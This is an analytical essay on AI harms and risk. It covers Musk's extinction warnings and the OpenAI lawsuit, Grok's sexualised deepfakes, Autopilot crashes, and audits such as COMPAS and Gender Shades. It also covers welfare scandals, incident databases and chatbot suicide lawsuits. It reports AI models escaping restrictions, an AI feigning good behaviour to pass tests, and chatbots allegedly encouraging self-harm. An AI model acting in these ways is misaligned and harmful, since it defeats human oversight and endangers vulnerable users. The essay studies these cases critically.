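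Musk traces OpenAI to a 2015 argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, according to Musk, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk wanted a nonprofit to counterbalance Google, and gave OpenAI at least $38 million. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that the founders had realised by 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control, lost a power struggle with Sam Altman, and left in 2018. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI has since merged with his rocket company SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI.

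Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Testifying in April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk's side at $5,000 an hour, told the court that AI's dangers included discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation. He also warned of a race in which the first company to build AGI takes everything.

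On 18 May the jury took only two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether AI could kill anyone. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

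Musk sounded much calmer in July, when The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, interviewed him. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. He saw no way to stop this. Even if there were a stop button, he said, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all".

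Minton Beddoes asked Musk twice about his 10 to 20% estimate. The first time he said the risk was "not zero", and the second time he talked about the heat death of the universe. He gave no number in either answer, although IBTimes UK reported that he had repeated the estimate. He did say yes when she asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds.

In September Musk spoke by video to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Asked whether everybody would be dead in ten years, he joked that we will all die one day anyway. Habertürk's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* also reports that he gave an example of a real disaster, in which an AI takes over military systems and orders a nuclear launch. He cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign that sufficiently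 advanced models can escape their restrictions.

Musk proposed that the leading AI companies test each other's models before release. EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's own company and three or four Chinese firms as participants. He had already made the proposal in July, suggesting that competitors get a week or two with each new model. Governments would step in only if a company ignored a serious warning.

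Musk's proposal for peer review by rival labs would go further than existing cooperation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that six large companies share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum but do not show each other unreleased models. xAI isn't a member. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them, but they also have reasons to exaggerate, or to go easy on each other to avoid delaying launches. A week or two of testing would also give little protection against the kind of AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which would deliberately behave well to pass the tests.

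### What Musk added to Bostrom

The core of Musk's warning is Bostrom's argument. RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*, a Russian article on the July interview, reports that about ten years ago Musk was most frightened by AI that improves itself, and that he compared people in such a future to the machine's pet Labradors. This self-improvement scenario is close to Bostrom's fast takeoff. In July Musk argued that humans will not control something far cleverer than they are, any more than chimpanzees control humans. Bostrom's preface makes the same point about gorillas. The comparison may explain why people would lose control, but it doesn't explain why the machine would then harm them. To explain that, Musk needs Bostrom's premises about goals, but he offered the jury a choice between a future like *Terminator* and one like *Star Trek*.

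Musk adds dates, a percentage and a set of remedies, several of which are companies he owns. Roytburg reports that in court Musk presented Neuralink, which makes brain implants, as a way to make AI safe by merging it with people. He also described SpaceX as a kind of insurance policy against the end of life on Earth. A colony on Mars would protect humanity against many disasters on Earth, but it would be much less useful against a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes, which would probably seek resources on Mars too.

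Musk's first remedy, OpenAI, did not work as he had hoped. He told Minton Beddoes that creating it, and having Anthropic split off from it, had sped AI up, which "wasn't really my intention". The idea was reasonable. If the danger is that one project gets a decisive lead, a second project makes that less likely, though it also gives the first a reason to hurry.

No method has been published for the percentage. Sergei Karelov, an AI researcher, told RTVI that no formal estimate is possible. Alexei Lukatsky, a security consultant, told RTVI that the figure is a subjective expert probability, and that nobody has records showing that 17 out of a hundred earlier civilisations perished after building AGI.

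Subjective probabilities can be useful. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can check how often it rained on days with that forecast and adjust. Musk can't check his estimate of extinction risk this way, but he could break it into steps, as Bostrom's argument allows, so that others could see which step they disagreed with.

Reports also differ on what Musk's 10 to 20% estimate refers to. Some call it the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while Minton Beddoes described it as the chance that killer robots wipe out humanity. The difference matters because many catastrophes would leave most people alive. Musk did not specify a time period either. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance of disaster within ten years means a yearly risk of 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%. A 20% chance over a century means about 0.2% a year. Both figures are consistent with what Musk has said,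 but they would justify quite different policies.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

While Musk was warning about future machines, his companies were selling AI products that were already harming people. On 29 December 2025, X, the social network Musk owns, added a feature that let users have Grok, a general-purpose model, alter photographs of real people. A user could type a request such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", and Grok would post the result publicly on X. Making such pictures had previously taken some skill, but the feature required only a one-sentence request.

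The best-known count of Grok's sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted on X over 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. CCDH counted 12,995 as sexualised, or 65%. That rate implies about three million sexualised images in total, and CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children.

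The sample is large enough to make the 65% fairly precise, if the images were classified correctly. The figure for children is much less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, yet some writers report "at least" 23,000.

CCDH's definition was also broad. It included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. The estimate of three million images therefore does not mean that there were three million victims. Some people asked for pictures of themselves, and Musk reposted one of himself in a bikini.

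The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the new year and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them, according to Computer Weekly. The percentages are not directly comparable because the definitions and dates differ, but the number of images was very large by every count.

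Someone had Grok turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that this post was still up on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample. Some of the images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts.

X first restricted the feature to paying users, on 9 January. When British ministers moved towards a ban, Musk called it "any excuse for censorship" and later posted an image of Prime Minister Keir Starmer in a bikini. In mid-January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling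 of illegal content* reports that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented.

Several countries blocked Grok, and some of them lifted the block after X added safeguards. Legal processes have been slower and have produced little so far. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October, Ofcom said it had finished gathering a large amount of evidence but had not yet decided whether X broke the law. It couldn't investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots, but SpaceXAI agreed to restrict the app for British users.

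The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the risk assessments that EU law requires X, as a very large platform, to produce every year. X has filed three, and none mentions Grok. One classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting from internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when tens of millions of people were using it.

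That last figure comes from the press, and no regulator has confirmed it. If it is right, it is hard to reconcile with Musk's warnings. The misuse of a tool that undresses people in photographs was foreseeable without a theory of superintelligence. The EU has since banned such tools.

### Crashes with Autopilot on

Tesla's Autopilot is weak AI, since it only helps to drive a car. It steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. A system that works well most of the time encourages the driver to stop watching, so the driver may not be ready to take over when it fails. The name "Autopilot" and Tesla's advertising may make this worse.

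On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) puts the damages at about $43 million compensatory and $200 million punitive.

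The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla blames the crash on McGee's recklessness rather than any defect in the car. The plaintiffs reply that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla and argue that such large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. They want the appeal court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive part at three times the compensation. The cap would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

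A second case concerned Musk's own statements. On 18 February 2023, Genesis Mendoza Martinez's Model S hit a fire engine parked across a Californian motorway at the scene of an earlier accident. He died, and his brother was seriously injured. Data from the car showed that Autopilot had been on for 12 minutes. His family said he had believed the car could drive itself because of the name "Autopilot" and statements like Musk's that it was probably better than a human driver. Tesla replied that he had ignored the manual and the car's warnings.

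The judge let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward in May 2025. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that he called the name Autopilot misleading, while Yeniçağ's *Tesla'dan otopilot davasında sürpriz karar* reports only that he found it plausible that the name could mislead. The second account seems likelier, because the ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. A jury would have had to decide the claim itself, but Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, without admitting liability.

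Lawsuits can't show how common such crashes are, especially when most end in settlements. A better count comes from the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, which reviewed 956 crashes before closing an investigation in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. However, this count doesn't give a crash rate. To find out whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, researchers would have to compare crashes per mile with and without it on similar roads, and include the crashes it prevented.

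First reports can also wrongly blame the software. After a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrides Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). In the Florida case, too, the jury placed most of the responsibility on others rather than Tesla.

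### Sincerity and self-interest

Musk's warnings began before he had an AI company to promote, and he spent tens of millions of dollars on a nonprofit because of them. Building AI is also consistent with fearing it. If Musk believes that nobody can stop AI, he would lose his influence by staying out, without saving anyone. He said more or less this to Minton Beddoes when he told her that one could be sad about it or "join the club". His new optimism is consistent with his old estimate, since a 20% chance of catastrophe leaves an 80% chance of avoiding it. He has also admitted that OpenAI made things worse by his own standards, which isn't obviously something a salesman would say.

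But influence only helps if Musk uses it to make AI safer, and the Grok case is evidence that he did not. He launched a rival to OpenAI in the same year he signed a letter asking for a pause, and Gonzalez Rogers said at the trial that "despite these risks" he was building a company in the same field. OpenAI's lawyers attributed his lawsuit to "sour grapes" and a wish to help xAI. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that optimism "conveniently serves his own interests".

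The timing fits the cynical reading fairly well. While suing a competitor, Musk told a jury that AI could kill everyone. In his first long interview after SpaceX sold shares to the public, he advised people to enjoy the ride. His proposal for mutual testing would let SpaceXAI examine its rivals' best models before release and would limit government involvement, though it would also let those rivals examine Grok. The cynical reading is weakest for 2014 and 2015, when he had much less to gain. He probably believed the warnings then and still does to some extent, but what he emphasises now probably depends partly on what he is selling. Outsiders can't determine how much of what he says reflects belief and how much reflects commercial interest.

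Fortunately, they don't need to. Testimony is evidence for a danger only if the witness would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is gravely dangerous. She supposes that Musk would certainly have noticed and almost certainly have spoken up if it were, so she puts the chance of a warning at 90% in that case, and at 60% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing him should raise her estimate to

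(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.

If she then learns that warnings are good for his business, she might decide that he would have spoken up 90% of the time either way. Her estimate then goes back to 5%, not to zero, because a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. People who dismiss the danger because Musk profits from talking about it mistakenly treat his motive as evidence against it.

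Musk's fame explains why so many people have heard his warning, but his 240 million followers don't make it more likely to be correct. He took the central argument from Bostrom, so anyone who has already weighed that argument would count it twice by treating Musk's warning as separate evidence.

The record of Musk's products is only limited evidence about the probability of catastrophe. Some critics of Bostrom expect people to notice danger and stop in time. Musk had warned about AI for eleven years when X released a tool whose abuse was entirely predictable, and the first response was to charge for the tool. This is a weak reason to doubt that fear of AI makes a developer careful, since a company that tolerates a scandal over images might still stop short of something that could kill its own staff and customers.

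## Harms found by audits, public inquiries and incident records

Many harms from weak AI are harder to see than the Autopilot crashes and the Grok pictures, where the people involved could at least find out what had happened to them. A defendant who stays in jail partly because of a risk score doesn't know how the program arrived at the number, and he can't tell from his own case whether it treats people like him worse than others. Finding that out takes an audit or a public inquiry. People who claim that such harm is growing usually cite incident databases, but these mostly collect news reports and are poorly suited to proving it.

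### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, is the stock example of present harm. Northpointe sold it to American courts and jails. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica article that made the program famous, compared two people in Florida. COMPAS rated a young black woman as high risk after she took a child's bicycle and scooter, and it rated a white man with convictions for armed robbery as low risk after he shoplifted. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

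A pair like that proves very little, since any program that predicts behaviour will sometimes be wrong. The main evidence is in a companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe calculates its scores from 137 questions and keeps the exact calculation secret, so the reporters tested the program from outside. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. Then they matched names and dates of birth against public criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

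COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or higher as a flag. The main results cover 7,214 people, most of them black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
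| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

The program's overall accuracy was similar for black defendants (64%) and white defendants (67%), but its errors differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it was nearly twice as likely to flag black defendants as white ones. Among those who did, it was much more likely to miss white defendants.

ProPublica did not notice a flaw in its data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that among people with less than two years of follow-up, the reporters had kept some who had a new arrest but dropped those who did not. This makes reoffending look more common than it was, which affects the second and last rows of the table. It has little effect on the error rates that caused the scandal, because ProPublica calculated one only among people with a new arrest and the other only among people without one.

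Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the gap between 51% and 39%, and some of the black defendants whom the program seemed to have flagged correctly had done nothing that a white defendant would have been arrested for.

The audit also does not show that the program caused harm, because it covers whom the program flagged but not what judges did with the flags. The score did no harm if a judge ignored it, and judges would have made mistakes without it too, perhaps worse ones. To measure the harm, researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without the score in similar cases.

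### How the score could be both fair and unfair

Northpointe replied that a flag meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white ones had a new arrest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property *predictive parity*. What ProPublica had looked for is *error rate balance*, which requires that the program make each type of mistake equally often in both groups. She proved that an imperfect score with predictive parity cannot also have error rate balance if the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof rests on one equation:

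**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend (in practice, who have a new arrest).
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

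Predictive parity means that PPV is the same for both groups. If FNR is also the same, only *p* can still differ on the right-hand side, and when it does, FPR must differ too.

An invented example shows why. Each group has 1,000 members, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and have a flag (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
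| Have a flag in total (of whom 70% reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| Have a flag but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 ≈ 13% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more of its members. In both groups, 30% of the flags are wrong. But group A also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so its wrong flags are spread over fewer people. A member of group A who doesn't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. This can happen even if the program doesn't use race and nobody involved is prejudiced.

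The equation guarantees some imbalance in Broward County, but it doesn't determine the size. COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of black ones, which lowered the white false positive rate further. If it had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did of black ones, and the other white figures had stayed the same, the equation gives a white false positive rate of 32% instead of 23%. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the imbalance either. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance when only people with higher scores were flagged, as some critics thought ProPublica should have done. ProPublica found that under a stricter cut-off black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

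A court could make the false positive rates equal by using a different cut-off for each race, but a flag would then mean a different chance of a new arrest depending on the defendant's race. That would be hard to defend and probably illegal. Both sides had their figures right but were answering different questions. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged person is to reoffend, while a defendant who would not reoffend is concerned with his chance of being treated as though he would.

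Statistics can't settle which question matters more, as Chouldechova herself insists when she calls fairness a social and ethical concept.

The effect of a risk score depends largely on how it is used. She considers a hypothetical rule under which a flag brings a longer penalty. If a flag added 100 days in custody, black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend would spend about 21 more days in custody, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If a flag brought help with housing or drug treatment instead, the same imbalance might work in black defendants' favour.

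The program also overstated women's risk relative to men's. Among people with the highest scores, 61% of the men had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of the women, so the program's scores for men and women failed even the standard that its maker, Northpointe, preferred. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Gender Shades and later tests of face analysis

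In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. They chose a task whose answers they could check at once, whereas ProPublica had to wait two years for each outcome.

Existing collections of test photographs were no use for comparing skin types, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. The two researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which they divided into lighter and darker halves. They ran the programs in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

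| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company that published only the bottom row could fairly have called its product about 90% accurate. Even separate figures for sex and for skin type would not have shown how badly the programs did on darker-skinned women.

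To test whether lower-quality portraits from the African countries explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern there. Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, getting 24% of them wrong. As a possible explanation, they suggest that skin colour may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

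Mislabelling a politician's portrait does little harm in itself, and the police use facial recognition for a different task, identifying people. The study is still good evidence of a defect and a reason to test other products for it. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. It was 31% for Amazon, which the first study had not covered. These improvements fit the idea that companies fix the defects auditors publish, though three companies are too few to prove it.

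### Audits in 2025 and 2026

The defect persists in products with more serious uses. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, of a program that police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, it wrongly produced a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. As in 2018, the average for a whole race hid a large difference between women and men. The rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men.

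Audits of general-purpose models give less consistent results. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An and colleagues, 2025) had several models score about 361,000 invented CVs in which only the details that signalled race and sex varied at random. The models tended to favour women and mark down black men, with differences of a few percentage points in the chance of being hired. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added realistic details about the employer and told the models to be selective. Its models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12% in interview rates. An employer therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way with the employer's own instructions as it did in an audit.

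*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair program for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city found that the program wrongly flagged migrants too often, and adjusted the training data until this bias had nearly disappeared. In a trial on real applications, the program was biased in a different way, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women too often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it. The trial worked as an audit should, finding these problems before the program could hurt many people.

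Few AI systems get this much scrutiny. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, reviewed what the developers of seven leading models had published. Nearly all reported scores on shared tests of ability. Most results were missing for nine shared tests of safety, bias and related matters, and only one model had results for more than two of them. Developers also run private tests, but outsiders can't compare the results. Stanford HAI concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist, so nobody can say with confidence whether AI systems in general are becoming more or less biased.

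### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Audits measure a program's errors. Public inquiries start with the people who were harmed and trace what caused the harm, so they often conclude that the program was only part of the cause.

Dutch parents can get an advance from the state towards the cost of childcare. For years the tax authority reclaimed the whole amount over small faults in the paperwork, such as a missing signature or a contribution that a parent could not prove. Families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials often classed the debt as the result of intent or gross negligence, which barred the parents from an ordinary repayment plan. Some lost their homes. The state at first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and it has since recognised more than 40,000.

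A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in late 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed the tax authority, successive ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Parliament had demanded toughness on fraud, and the courts had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

From 2013 the tax authority used a program that had learned from past applications to give new ones a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

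But the all-or-nothing rule was older than the program, and many parents came under suspicion in other ways. When investigators decided that a childcare agency was crooked, they stopped benefits for all its customers, assuming that most of them were cheating. Under a reasonable rule, a high score would have led only to an annoying letter. The program helped to decide which parents suffered and made foreign parents more likely to be among them, but the law and the officials determined how much they suffered.

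One of the worst harms attributed to the affair is hard to establish. More than a thousand children of affected parents had gone into care, and many people in the Netherlands blamed the affair. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the affair had made children more likely to be taken into care. The affair may still have broken up some families, but the total does not show how many children were taken from their parents because of it.

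### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which is on most lists of AI disasters, used no machine learning. Its central calculation was simple division.

Australians on welfare had to report their earnings every fortnight. To find people who had claimed too much, the government took each person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She had correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average made it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 each fortnight. The government demanded money from her unless she could produce payslips that might be several years old.

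In approving a settlement in 2021, a federal judge said the Australian government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

An Australian royal commission, which can compel testimony and documents, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found facts that no test of the software could have revealed. The welfare department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law, but officials went ahead without one. When a tribunal member ruled against the method in 2017, the government avoided a binding judgment by not appealing. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

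Before Robodebt, officials had used averages in a limited way, with a person checking the file. Automation removed most of the checking and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It was a large part of the cause of the harm, since clerks working by hand could not have wronged so many people so quickly. But because the software's intelligence had little to do with the harm, Robodebt is better evidence about what governments will do with cheap automation than about the dangers of AI.

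Inquiries like these are the best way to explain how harm happened, but they are slow, expensive and rare. Governments usually set them up only after a scandal has become enormous. Two disasters are too few to show how many other automated government systems work badly or well.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases can cover a wider range of cases than inquiries. The AI Incident Database, started in 2020, records events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public submit cases, and human editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough to include them. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, compared with 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. It warns that the collection is skewed towards English-language media and conspicuous cases.

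The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor picks out AI incidents from the groups. Stanford HAI reports that the monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months. At that average, the OECD would record about 3,900 incidents a year, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Two counts of the same thing should not differ that much, so at least one of them depends mainly on how its makers collect cases.

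The OECD also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. By early December 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined. One entry, dated 2 December, is a warning by Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity. In the entry's explanation, an AI system classified the warning as a "credible potential future harm". Using the total as a measure of present harm would therefore count warnings like this one.

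Human editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 come from Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population, because fake videos around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press. He says such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The date an incident was added can also mislead, because the incident may have happened years earlier. One of the additions is the wrongful arrest of a woman in Maryland in June 2021 after a face-recognition lead.

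The database grew by 466 incidents in the twelve months from August 2025 to the end of July 2026, if its editors skipped no numbers. Atherton's 2025 *AI Incident Roundup* starts at number 1153 in August 2025, and the numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

Whether AI is becoming more harmful is another matter, because a count depends on three quantities:

**Recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded**

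Recorded incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If the same share of harms was recorded in both years, harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 41% if use grew by only 10%. Nobody knows how much use grew, since a count would have to cover everything from chatbot conversations to automated welfare decisions. The share of harms recorded also changes when newspapers become more interested in AI.

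The OECD has also measured AI incidents as a share of all AI news. It says on its website that this share has fallen, while an OECD talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, describes it as stable. Either result is a useful corrective to alarming charts, but more articles about AI companies' stocks would also lower the share, even if AI did no less harm. The OECD's *Event Registry data* indicates that the OECD changed its method in November 2024, so comparisons across that date need care.

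Surveys can give rates because the number of respondents is known. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The respondents were business leaders, who may not know about every incident and have reasons not to mention some, and the survey left out China. Still, it suggests a much smaller change than the rise from 233 to 362.

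### Chatbots and self-harm

Incident records are more useful for drawing attention to a new type of harm. Some recent entries, for example, involve claims that chatbots have encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Atherton lists the case of Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in conversations before her suicide. In another entry, from the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. The editors rightly include "allegedly" in both titles.

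The first prominent lawsuit concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

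The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting round its safeguards. Both accounts of what ChatGPT said could be accurate, since a long series of conversations can contain both good and terrible advice.

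Cases like these have better evidence than most because a court can read the conversations word for word. It is much harder to establish what would have happened otherwise. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week about 1.2 million of its 800 million users (0.15%) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever the chatbot did. The chatbot may also have talked others out of suicide, and they will never appear in an incident database. The logs may show that a chatbot behaved indefensibly towards one boy, but to learn whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not use them.

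### Rare and very large losses

Audits, public inquiries and incident records depend on harm that has already happened, or on errors common enough to appear in a test. They can establish who was hurt and how, often beyond reasonable dispute, but they are of very little use for assessing an enormous disaster that is unlikely in any given year.

If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that killed 8 million people, the average toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, making it one of the worst harms from AI. But a perfect ten-year record would have a 99% chance of containing no such attack. Averaging the recorded harms, which works well for biased scores and wrongful debts, would then give an estimate of zero for this danger.

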